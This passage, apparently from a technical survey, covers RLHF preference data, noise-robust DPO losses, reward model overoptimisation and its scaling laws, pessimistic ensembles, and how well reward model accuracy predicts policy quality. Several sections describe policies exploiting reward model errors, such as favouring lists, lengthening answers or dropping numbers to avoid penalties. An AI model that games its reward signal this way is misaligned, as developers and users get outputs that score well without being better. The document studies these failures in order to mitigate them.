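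Annotators often disagree about which response is better. Cho and colleagues analysed 10,461 comparisons from MultiPref, a dataset in which several people judged each pair. Annotators were unanimous on 42% of the comparisons and split on 46%, and most called a tie on the remaining 12%.

When annotators' values differ, a single reward model trained on their labels learns something like an average, and a policy that maximises its reward will mostly serve the larger group. Noise correction could make this worse by treating the minority's labels as mistakes. The remedy is to record who prefers what and to train for more than one kind of user. But some apparent differences in values arise because annotators read the instructions differently. As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator and emotionally supportive to another, and clearer instructions could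 fix that.

Checking annotators against an expert is a poor test of effort. On a pair that divides people 60 to 40, a careful annotator matches a careful expert 52% of the time, and someone guessing at random matches 50% of the time. Liu, Wang and colleagues propose checking annotators against themselves instead. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) adds questions that nearly everyone answers the same way. A careful annotator gets almost all of these right, while a guesser gets half. The questions must look like ordinary ones, or annotators will be careful only when they spot a test. In experiments with paid participants, these questions revealed people's behaviour better than the attention checks usually used in surveys.

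### Losses that allow for wrong labels

Developers who can't improve the labels can change the loss. Chowdhury and colleagues designed a version of DPO whose average under random flips equals the ordinary loss on clean labels. Let $\ell$ be the DPO loss for a pair as labelled and $\bar\ell$ the loss with the two responses swapped. The corrected loss is

$$\hat\ell = \frac{(1-e)\,\ell - e\,\bar\ell}{1-2e}$$

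If a policy gives the better response a 73% chance of winning, the DPO loss is 0.31 when the label is right and 1.31 when it is wrong. With a flip rate of $e = 0.2$, the corrected losses are −0.02 for a right label and 1.65 for a wrong one. Since 80% of labels are right, the corrected loss averages 0.31, the same as if no label had flipped. However, the method needs an estimate of the flip rate and assumes that the rate is the same for every pair.

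PLC-DPO, the method of Cho and colleagues, tries to work out which labels are wrong. Let $m$ be the policy's implicit reward for the preferred response minus that for the rejected one. A large negative $m$ means that the policy strongly disagrees with the label. After a warm-up with ordinary DPO, the method compares $m$ with its recent average and assigns three weights that add up to one, for a correct label, a flipped label and a tie:

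$$\ell_{\text{PLC}} = -\,q_{\text{correct}} \log \sigma(m) \;-\; q_{\text{flipped}} \log \sigma(-m) \;+\; q_{\text{tie}} \log\!\big(1 + e^{|m|}\big)$$

The first term is ordinary DPO, the second is DPO with the label reversed, and the third pulls $m$ towards zero. If $m = -2$ and the weights are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, ordinary DPO would push $m$ up by 0.88. The three terms instead push by +0.18, −0.08 and +0.09, for a net push of about 0.18. The final loss mixes this three-term loss with ordinary DPO, and the three-term loss counts for more when one weight is clearly the largest.

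Cho and colleagues tested the method by flipping labels in two datasets and training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model. The table gives win rates against DPO trained on the same labels, with a Skywork reward model as the judge. ROPO is another noise-robust method.

| Win rate over DPO (%) | Original labels | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nectar: PLC-DPO | 50.0 | 56.5 | 72.3 |
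| Nectar: ROPO | 25.9 | 56.5 | 69.3 |
| ORPO dataset: PLC-DPO | 50.9 | 60.5 | 69.5 |
| ORPO dataset: ROPO | 50.3 | 62.0 | 68.7 |

Part of the rise comes from DPO getting worse, since it was trained on the same damaged labels. A harder test compares PLC-DPO trained on damaged labels with DPO trained on the original ones. In that test, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 30% of UltraFeedback's labels flipped, PLC-DPO still won 62% of comparisons, though on only 80 questions. The win rate also depends on the judge. With the original UltraFeedback labels and a 7-billion-parameter model, PLC-DPO beat DPO on 77% of those questions when the reward model was the judge, but on 61% when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was.

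Correcting the reward model instead has improved the policy less. Pan, Yang and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, then trained a reward model without the examples whose labels conflicted with those of similar text. This reduced its squared error from 0.089 to 0.057. A Qwen policy trained against this reward model gave safe responses to 74.5% of the prompts in HarmBench, a safety test, compared with 72.7% for a policy trained against the uncorrected one.

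These experiments count against a strong version of the ceiling reading, in which standard algorithms already extract everything they can from their labels. With 30% of labels flipped, training on the same pairs with a different loss raised the win rate by about 20 points. With the original labels of Nectar and the ORPO dataset, the same loss gained almost nothing, so the value of a better algorithm depended on how bad the data were. PLC-DPO uses the policy itself to find wrong labels, and it detects random flips moderately well. Given one flipped and one untouched pair, it ranks the flipped one as more likely to be wrong about 73% of the time. If the policy has the same bias as the labellers, PLC-DPO has no basis for flagging the labels that reflect it.

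## Does the reward model set a ceiling that no optimiser can pass?

A reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons, so it makes mistakes even when every label is correct. When a policy exploits those mistakes, the result is overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reported the first systematic measurements of this effect.

Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work instead of human labellers, because tracking true quality with people would have taken far too many labels. This gold model marked the response it scored higher in each pair as the preferred one. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 of these labels, then optimised a GPT-3 policy against each proxy. Because the gold model could score any response, they could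 track the gold reward throughout optimisation.

They used two optimisers. One was PPO. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ responses to a prompt and returns the one with the highest proxy reward, without changing the model's weights. With both, the gold reward rose at first and later fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. The gain in gold reward, $R$, closely followed these formulas:

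$$\text{best-of-}n:\;\; R = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad\qquad \text{PPO}:\;\; R = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The constant $a$ sets how fast the gold reward rises and $b$ sets how strongly the curve bends down. Both differ between optimisers. If $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$, the best-of-$n$ gain peaks at 1.25 when the KL divergence is 6.25, and falls back to zero when the divergence reaches 25. Larger reward models had a smaller $b$ and reached higher gold rewards. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using samples of up to 1,000 responses, and it still held for samples of up to 60,000.

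PPO peaked at a higher gold reward than best-of-$n$ did against the same reward model. The height of the peak therefore depended on the optimiser as well as the reward model, and the best-of-$n$ peak wasn't a ceiling for every optimiser.

The KL penalty, the usual protection against overoptimisation, did little in this experiment. At any given KL divergence, adding the penalty raised the proxy reward but not the gold reward. Its effect was much like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their settings.

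With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Above that, more comparisons raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimisation. Using four times as many comparisons made a substantial difference, but training on the same ones four times instead of once changed nothing. Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of dataset size.

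Random error in the scores can't explain why the gold reward falls. Suppose that each proxy score is the gold reward plus independent noise, and that both are normally distributed with equal variance. Responses that score 2 above average then have a gold reward about 1 above average, and those that score 4 above have one about 2 above. Half the apparent gain is false, but a higher score still means a better response on average. For the gold reward to fall, the errors have to get worse as the policy moves away from the text the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were always better in that text, for example, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

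### The same curve without a separate reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found the same rise and fall with DPO, which has no separate reward model to exploit, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024). They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and a third pairwise loss called SLiC, each with seven values of $\beta$. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. The PPO formula fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, although a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well as the formula. When the KL penalty was weak, most runs peaked after a quarter of the data and then got worse.

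Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to preference pairs only partly determining the policy. Suppose three responses, A, B and C, are equally likely at first, and the dataset contains two conflicting labels, one ranking A above B and the other B above A. The DPO loss is lowest when A and B are equally probable. A policy that gives each of them 50% achieves this, but so does one that gives each of them 0.5% and puts 99% on C, which no labeller has seen. Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of possible responses, so a policy could shift probability to many unlabelled responses in this way without raising the loss.

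The IPO loss was less prone to overoptimisation than DPO or SLiC, and the largest model trained with IPO showed little or none. Correcting the loss for length didn't remove overoptimisation.

### A limit set by the number of comparisons

All these curves describe particular optimisers, whereas a ceiling has to hold for every one. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias prove such a limit in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, for a simplified model of preference training with these ingredients:

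- There is a large pool of possible responses. The gold reward of each is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$.
- A prompt makes each response in the pool a possible answer with probability $p$. The larger $p$ is, the more a comparison made for one prompt helps with others.
- The dataset contains $M$ comparisons, on pairs chosen without knowledge of the rewards.
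- The starting policy picks among the possible answers without regard to reward, so its average reward is $\mu$.
- The trained policy can use all the labels, but its average KL divergence from the starting policy is at most $K$.

Let $\Delta$ be the trained policy's average gold reward minus $\mu$. Then, with natural logarithms,

$$\Delta \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The proof finds one limit from the KL budget and another from the data, and the smaller of the two applies.

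The KL limit holds because a policy that stays close to the starting one can't pick unusually good responses very often. A standard inequality makes this exact. For any positive number $t$,

$$t\,\Delta \;\le\; K + \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{t(R-\mu)}\big] \;\le\; K + \tfrac{1}{2}t^2\sigma^2$$

where $R$ is the gold reward of a response from the starting policy $\pi_0$. The last step uses the normal distribution. Dividing by $t$ gives $\Delta \le K/t + t\sigma^2/2$, which is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

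The data limit comes from counting. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses. Since the rewards are independent, the labels contain no information about any other response, so any other response is worth $\mu$ on average. The policy therefore can't do better than always picking the best of the compared responses that suit the prompt, and there are at most $2pM$ of those on average. Let $Z$ be the amount by which the best of them exceeds $\mu$, or zero if none does. Then $e^{tZ}$ is at most 1 plus the sum of $e^{t(R_i-\mu)}$ over those responses, which gives

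$$t\,\Delta \;\le\; \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{tZ}\big] \;\le\; \log(1+2pM) + \tfrac{1}{2}t^2\sigma^2$$

This is the earlier expression with $\log(1+2pM)$ in place of $K$, so the same choice of $t$ finishes the proof. Neither argument depends on the training algorithm, and both also hold for noisy labels.

With $p = 0.01$, the limits are:

| Comparisons | Compared responses that suit a prompt, at most | KL budget at which the two limits meet | Largest possible gain |
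|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 3.0 | 2.5σ |
| 10,000 | 200 | 5.3 | 3.3σ |
| 100,000 | 2,000 | 7.6 | 3.9σ |
| 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 9.9 | 4.5σ |

A team that goes from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons pays for ten times as many labels and raises its ceiling by a fifth. In this model the data do set the ceiling, but collecting more of the same data soon becomes a poor way to raise it. Each tenfold increase in data also justifies raising the KL budget by about 2.3. For best-of-$n$ sampling, a KL divergence of 5.3 corresponds to choosing from about 550 responses and one of 7.6 to choosing from about 5,400.

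### How close can a policy get?

Aouad and colleagues also prove that some choice of pairs, with a suitable policy, comes within a constant factor of the limit, but the gap is still large at realistic sizes. Their construction compares every pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses. With 100,000 comparisons, that is 447 responses, and if $p = 0.01$, four or five of them suit a given prompt. The best of these is only about 1σ above average, while the limit is 3.9σ.

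Much of that gap comes from how the pairs were chosen. A sorting program picks each comparison based on earlier results, and with error-free labels it could rank about 8,000 responses using the same 100,000 comparisons. About 80 of them would suit the prompt, and the best of those would be about 2.4σ above average. The proof doesn't cover this kind of adaptive labelling, which Aouad and colleagues leave for future work. But the example suggests that the same number of labels can produce very different results, depending on how the comparisons are chosen.

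To test the predicted growth with dataset size, they ran a larger version of the gold-model experiment. A 70-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled up to 300,000 pairs, and the proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. For ten dataset sizes, they recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-$n$ reached on 128 new prompts, with $n$ up to 8,192. They tried a second optimiser, which reweights those sampled responses the way ideal KL-penalised training would.

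For the smallest proxy with clean labels and best-of-$n$, the predicted curve, $c_0 + c_1\sqrt{\log M}$, explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 80.3% for a straight line in $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for one in $M$. Across all ten combinations of proxy size, label noise and optimiser, it explained between 94.7% and 99.2%.

So returns to more labels clearly diminish fast, but the fits give little evidence of where the ceiling is. Both constants were free, so the experiment tested the shape of the curve and not whether rewards stay below the limit. Even the shape is uncertain, since a straight line in $\log M$ explained 99.0% in the first case and did slightly better than the predicted curve for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. The experiment also didn't train a policy, since both optimisers select from responses that the starting model had already written.

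### What the limit leaves out

The assumption that rewards are independent matters most, because real reward models generalise. Labels showing that people prefer correct names in one answer are also evidence about names in every other answer. In the experiment, none of the responses to the 128 test prompts had appeared in any comparison, so the reward model could not have done better than chance if the labels had contained no information about other responses. All of the measured gain therefore came from generalisation. The theorem represents generalisation only through the single number $p$, which nobody has measured for a real system.

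Generalisation could even remove the data limit. If the gold reward depended on ten features of a response, then with enough comparisons the reward model could learn how much each feature counts and score any response correctly, leaving only the KL limit. Real preferences fall somewhere between this case and one where each response's reward is a separate random draw.

The probabilities of real starting policies also contain some information about quality. Suppose that a fine-tuned model gives the right answer to a question 70% of the time and a wrong one 30% of the time. A policy that always gives the more likely answer is right every time, with a KL divergence of 0.36 from the fine-tuned model and no labels. With $M = 0$ the theorem allows no gain, because it assumes that the starting policy's probabilities contain no such information.

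The assumption that rewards are normally distributed is less of a concern for the fit. Gold rewards were skewed towards low values on all four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined, and the curve still fitted. But the KL limit requires very high rewards to be very rare, and the same condition matters for the reward model's errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) showed that if large errors are common enough, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high proxy reward while being no better than the model it started from, even with a KL penalty.

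For example, suppose the reward model wrongly gives one response a score of 10,000, and the starting policy writes it once in a million times. A policy that writes it 1% of the time, but is otherwise unchanged, gains 100 points of average proxy reward with a KL divergence of only 0.08 from the starting policy. Kwa and colleagues found no sign of such extreme errors in the reward models they tested, which were consistent with light-tailed error. Under light-tailed error, loosening the KL penalty can raise true quality without limit. Gao and colleagues still saw gold rewards fall in ordinary training, so extreme errors are probably not the usual cause of that fall.

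### Lowering the scores that the reward model is unsure of

The theorem can explain why the gold reward levels off, but not why it falls. Aouad and colleagues show that the limit is nearly achievable by using an ideal proxy, which is the expected gold reward of each response given all the labels. With this proxy, a policy's average gold reward always equals its average proxy reward, so optimising harder never lowers the gold reward. Overoptimisation is therefore a fault in how the reward model turns labels into scores, and a better method could in principle fix it without new labels.

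No one can compute that ideal proxy for a large neural network. A practical substitute is pessimism: lowering a response's score when the reward model's estimate is uncertain. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) measures uncertainty with an ensemble of five reward models trained on the same data with different random seeds. It compares three ways of combining their scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple $\lambda$ of the variance.

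Suppose the five models score one response 3, 3, 3, 3 and −2, and all score another 1.5. The first response has the higher mean, 2 against 1.5. The lowest-score rule gives it −2 and the variance rule with $\lambda = 0.5$ gives it 0, while both rules give the second response 1.5. Both rules therefore select the second response, on which the models agree.

Coste and colleagues tested the rules on a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Choosing the best of 12,500 responses with an ensemble gave a final gold reward up to about 30% higher than with a single reward model. With a quarter of the labels flipped, the improvement was up to about 75%. Both pessimistic rules eliminated overoptimisation in this setting, but it still occurred with the mean when labels were noisy.

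These percentages probably overstate what a careful team would gain. They compare results at the end of the search, when the search against a single reward model may be well past the point where the gold reward peaks. A team that stopped at the peak would already have recovered part of the difference, although it would need to know the gold reward to find the peak.

In PPO training, pessimism reduced overoptimisation but didn't eliminate it without some KL penalty. With a pessimistic ensemble, a coefficient of 0.01 was enough and didn't noticeably reduce performance. A single reward model required 0.2, which restricted the policy and considerably lowered its final gold reward. Ensembles also added to the gains from more labels and larger reward models, so the algorithm and the data weren't substitutes.

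Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three rules are versions of one formula. If the reward $r$ of a response is uncertain, its pessimistic value is

$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

A large $\beta$ gives the mean score and a very small one gives the lowest score. For the disputed response above, $\beta = 1$ gives about −0.4. If the uncertainty is normally distributed with mean $m$ and variance $s^2$, the formula becomes $m - s^2/(2\beta)$, which is the variance rule with $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$. Hahami and colleagues suggest using the coefficient of the KL penalty for $\beta$, which leaves one less setting to tune, but they ran no experiments. The formula helps only if the uncertainty estimate is accurate, and with five reward models the estimated variance is typically wrong by about 70%.

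### Pessimism in DPO

DPO can use pessimism too. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies the lowest-score rule to the implicit rewards of several policies. *Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) uses no ensemble and concentrates on responses that the data hardly cover.

Suppose that a good response appears in most comparisons and a bad one in only one. If their rewards differ by 1, the bad response wins that comparison 27% of the time by chance, and DPO then raises that response's probability because of a single label. Rashidinejad and Tian prove that this problem can leave DPO, IPO and SimPO more than 0.15 short of the best available policy. In their example, which has three responses and rewards between 0 and 1, this happens with a probability of at least about 10% for any number of comparisons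 and any value of $\beta$, so staying close to the starting policy does not prevent it.

The paper's method, POWER-DL, has two parts. First, it trains the policy to do well under the least favourable reward function that still fits the labels. In practice, this adds a term that keeps preferred responses probable. Second, it lets each label drift towards the value at which its pair would stop changing the policy. Frequent comparisons change the policy before their labels have drifted far, while rare ones hardly change it. The table gives win rates on ArenaHard for 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models trained on the same pairs with each method.

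| ArenaHard win rate (%) | DPO | SimPO | POWER-DL |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, existing responses | 10.0 | 13.7 | 21.5 |
| HelpSteer2, model's own responses | 29.6 | 32.6 | 34.8 |
| UltraFeedback, existing responses | 13.3 | 16.4 | 17.3 |
| UltraFeedback, model's own responses | 38.4 | 26.8 | 41.5 |

POWER-DL gained 11.5 points over DPO on the 7,000 existing pairs from HelpSteer2 and between 3.1 and 5.2 points elsewhere. Pessimism doesn't account for all of the gain, because POWER-DL also averages log-probabilities over tokens, as SimPO does, and SimPO alone gained 3.7 of the 11.5 points. Still, like the results of the noise-robust losses, these gains count against the strong version of the ceiling reading. However, the method is guaranteed only to do about as well as the best policy that the data cover.

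### Errors that every reward model shares

An ensemble can detect an error only if its members disagree about it. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested this with human preference labels. They pre-trained five T5 models with different random seeds and fine-tuned each five times as a reward model. They could then compare ensembles whose members all came from one pre-trained model with ensembles whose members each came from a different one.

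In best-of-$n$ summarisation with 3-billion-parameter reward models, a single reward model achieved a win rate of 85.3% over the fine-tuned policy. An ensemble with shared pre-training reached 87.3%, and one with separate pre-training reached 90%. These gains are much smaller than those Coste and colleagues reported, and overoptimisation still occurred in some PPO runs, least often with separate pre-training.

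Some errors survived even with an ensemble of reward models. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a dialogue model with PPO against an ensemble, roughly 50% of its answers were written as lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was based on quality labels. When the reward was for factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers, which is an easy way to avoid mistakes. Every member of the ensemble had the same bias, so there was no disagreement to penalise.

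Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much averaging can achieve. If each of $J$ reward models has errors with variance $v$, and the errors of any two have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the average error is

$$v\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right)$$

With $v = 1$ and $\rho = 0.5$, five reward models reduce the variance to 0.6, and adding more can't reduce it below 0.5. Searching through more responses still finds larger errors. If the errors don't have heavy tails, the score of the best of $N$ responses overstates its quality by at most $\sqrt{2 \times \text{variance} \times \log N}$ on average, ignoring any error common to all responses to the prompt. For 100 responses, this bound is 3.0 with one reward model, 2.4 with five and 2.1 with infinitely many.

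Comparing scores within an ensemble also cannot reveal an error that all its reward models share. If every model adds 2 points for a list, the scores are the same as if lists really were worth 2 points more. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can tell these cases apart. Telling them apart requires outside information, such as an automatic check of the answers or new labels from people.

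New labels are most useful on responses the policy has started to write. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting a PPO run into $k$ rounds, with fresh labels and a new reward model for each, would add $b\,d\log k$ to the gold reward. The estimate assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same from round to round, and it can't hold for very large $k$. Fresh labels could probably have corrected the preference for lists. In Eisenstein and colleagues' data, lists were about equally common among preferred and rejected responses, so the labellers had not favoured them.

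## Does a more accurate reward model train a better language model?

The usual way to compare two reward models is to test them on preference pairs they haven't seen. A reward model's accuracy is the share of the $n$ test pairs in which it gives the preferred response the higher score:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)} \mathbb{1}\big[r(x,y_w) > r(x,y_l)\big]$$

The term in the sum is 1 if the ranking is right and 0 if wrong. An accuracy test takes little compute because it needs no policy training. Developers therefore use accuracy to judge whether a reward signal has improved, assuming that a more accurate reward model will produce a better policy.

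Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption when they built *RewardBench 2*, which has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. In most areas, the reward model must score one correct response above three wrong ones, so guessing gets 25% instead of the usual 50%. One area, called Ties, uses questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". The reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one and give the right answers similar scores. Reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench.

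### Selecting responses and training on them

Malik and colleagues first used 113 reward models for best-of-$n$ selection. Tülu 3, with no post-training beyond supervised fine-tuning, wrote 16 responses to each prompt from seven standard tests, and each reward model picked one response per prompt. The linear correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the average quality of its picks was 0.87.

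They then trained the same Tülu 3 model with PPO against 17 of the reward models. Before PPO, the Tülu 3 model averaged 54.1 on nine tests.

| Reward models used in PPO | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Policy's average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tülu 3, with matching prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Built on Tülu 3, trained on reversed labels | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Tülu 3, trained on other prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 57.0–58.5 |
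| Built on Llama 3.1 Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.5–56.4 |

Accuracy was useful for identifying the terrible reward models but not for choosing among the others. The three most accurate reward models hardly improved the policy, and among the nine in the first row, an accuracy gap of nearly 19 points made almost no difference. In the published scores, the correlation between accuracy and the policy's average score is about 0.72 across all 17 reward models. It falls to about −0.72 without the three that Malik and colleagues deliberately spoiled.

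Malik and colleagues attribute the poor results in the last two rows to a mismatch between the reward model and the policy. They think the reward model should come from the same line of models as the policy and learn from similar prompts. On this view, sharing a pre-trained model is not enough, because Tülu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct both descend from the same pre-trained Llama. A separate test found that reward models slightly favour text from their own family of models, which could be part of the cause. The explanation is plausible but not established, since only three reward models were built on Llama. The gap remained when they reran these models with a weaker KL penalty. They advise copying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model and applying it to one's own model, instead of downloading the finished reward model.

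A mismatch can't be the whole explanation, because an earlier experiment had no mismatch and accuracy still predicted results less well for PPO than for best-of-$n$. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) built ten reward models from one Llama 3 model by flipping different shares of the training labels. Each served in turn as the gold reward, with the other nine as proxies. They measured what share of the gain from training on the gold reward a policy kept when it was trained on a proxy instead. The proxy's accuracy correlated with this share at 0.75 for best-of-$n$ and 0.64 for PPO, and proxies of similar accuracy could lead to quite different policies.

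Unlike best-of-$n$, PPO moves the policy itself towards better responses, so errors among good responses matter more. Wen and colleagues found evidence of this when they varied the test pairs. Accuracy was most informative for best-of-$n$ on pairs of a middling and a poor response, and for PPO on pairs of a very good and a middling response. Accuracy was also a better predictor when they tested more responses per prompt, which supports the one-against-three format of RewardBench 2.

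Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) found in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* that reward models with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to produce policies that human voters rated lower. They had nine popular reward models score 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, then used DPO to train a Llama 3.1 model on the preference pairs from each reward model. Visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes on the nine resulting policies. The largest reward model, with 340 billion parameters, produced a policy rated 1172, compared with 1178 for the model before DPO.

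But their best predictor of the ratings was another kind of accuracy, measured on a set of 16,038 earlier votes from Chatbot Arena. Their evaluations reached a correlation of up to 0.77 (0.80 when they scored each reward model by its weaker categories of prompt). Some of this may reflect tastes that visitors to one website share. Still, the study is more a warning about the choice of test pairs than about accuracy in general.

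### Why an accurate reward model can train slowly

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, identified a property that accuracy leaves out. It is the reward variance, which measures how far apart the reward model's scores are for responses that the policy is likely to write:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-\bar r\big)^2\Big] = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,\,y'\sim\pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)^2\Big]$$

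Here $\bar r$ is the policy's average reward on the prompt, and $y$ and $y'$ are two independent responses. Unlike accuracy, variance depends on the gaps between the scores.

Suppose a policy writes four responses equally often. One reward model scores them, from worst to best, 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53. Another scores them 0.2, 0, 0.8 and 1, which puts the two worst in the wrong order. The first model ranks all six pairs correctly and the second only five, but the variance of the second model's scores is 0.17, which is 1,360 times the first's variance of 0.000125.

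Razin and colleagues prove that low variance slows training whatever the accuracy. Take the variance under the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts. The time needed to raise the policy's expected reward by a fixed amount is then at least of order

$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\Big)^{-1/3}$$

The bound applies to the gold reward as well as the proxy. If the variances in the example held for every prompt, the minimum time would be about 11 times as long (roughly the cube root of 1,360) with the perfectly accurate reward model. The bound is only a minimum, so high variance doesn't guarantee fast training.

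The reason is easiest to see if each response has its own adjustable number, or logit, $\theta_y$, and the policy's probabilities are proportional to $e^{\theta_y}$. At the start of training the KL penalty has no slope, so the gradient comes from the reward alone. Its component for response $y$ is

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}_\pi[r]}{\partial \theta_y} = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big)$$

Squaring these components and adding them up gives

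$$\sum_y \pi(y)^2\big(r(y)-\bar r\big)^2 \;\le\; \sum_y \pi(y)\big(r(y)-\bar r\big)^2 = \mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(y)\big]$$

since no probability exceeds 1. If the variance is tiny, the gradient is tiny too, and the objective is almost flat around the starting policy. The slope could in principle steepen quickly once training begins. Razin and colleagues rule this out by showing that the higher derivatives are small as well. Their theorem also covers real language models, in which responses share weights, and it is for this general case that they prove the bound with the exponent of one third.

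Multiplying every reward by 10 would raise the variance a hundredfold, but it wouldn't solve the problem, because in practice the algorithm estimates the gradient from a sample of responses, and larger rewards also increase the noise in that estimate. In preliminary experiments, rescaling didn't change the pattern of results.

A second theorem compares two reward models for policies with a separate logit for each response. Training with the first takes arbitrarily long to improve the gold reward, even though it ranks every pair correctly. The second ranks almost every pair wrongly, but training with it improves the gold reward quickly because it gives one very good response a much higher score than all the others. The example is extreme, and Razin and colleagues stress that accurate reward models don't inherently make training slow. At almost any level of accuracy, some reward models train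 a policy quickly and others slowly.

### An experiment with six reward models

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, and used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the gold reward. They trained five proxy reward models on preference pairs labelled by ArmoRM. The pairs came from the policy's own responses for 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 0% of prompts, depending on the reward model, and from UltraFeedback for the rest. They made a sixth reward model by shrinking the gaps between ArmoRM's scores without changing their order, which gave it perfect accuracy and low variance.

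They put all the rewards on a common scale, then trained the policy against each reward model with RLOO. Like GRPO, RLOO samples several responses per prompt and needs no value model. The table gives correlations across the six reward models after one pass through the prompts.

| Property of the reward model | Correlation with the gain in gold reward |
|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on the policy's own responses | −0.28 |
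| Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses | −0.51 |
| Variance and accuracy combined | 0.94 |

The perfectly accurate reward model with low variance improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes, training on one of the proxies even raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself. The gold reward model, ArmoRM, had a variance of 0.26, while the five trained proxies ranged from 0.31 to 0.63.

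The negative correlations for accuracy don't establish a general rule. They come from six reward models, one of which was built only to combine high accuracy with slow training, and Razin and colleagues note that other sets of reward models can give a different relation. Among the five trained models, variance rose from 0.31 to 0.63 as accuracy on the policy's own responses rose from 58.7% to 66.0%, so comparing those five can't show which property helped, and only the artificial model separates the two.

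Accuracy matters more the longer training continues. All these correlations describe the first of six training passes. With further training, the gold reward levelled off sooner when the policy was trained on the proxies than on ArmoRM itself, and sometimes it fell, which is overoptimisation. This was especially likely with reward models that were accurate on UltraFeedback but inaccurate on the policy's own responses. Policies trained on more accurate reward models also tended to reach a given gold reward with a smaller KL divergence from the starting policy.

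High variance doesn't help without accuracy either. In a second experiment with four public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy but the lowest RewardBench score. It produced the largest rise in proxy reward, but not the largest rise in gold reward.

### Errors that speed up training

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) uses the same gradient formula to show how some errors can help a policy learn. Suppose the best response to a prompt has a gold reward of 1 and a probability of 0.1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 10%, and all other responses have a reward of −1. The average reward is then about −0.82. The formula multiplies each response's advantage by its probability, which gives about 0.16 for the mediocre response and 0.0018 for the best one.

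The mediocre response's logit therefore rises about 90 times as fast, and the best response loses probability at first. Once the policy writes the mediocre response nearly every time, the average reward is close to 0.8 and progress almost stops. A reward model that wrongly scored the mediocre response −1 would avoid this delay. Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the best response starts out rare enough. The proof assumes that training on one response doesn't affect the others. If the mediocre response resembles the best one, learning it may not delay learning the best one.

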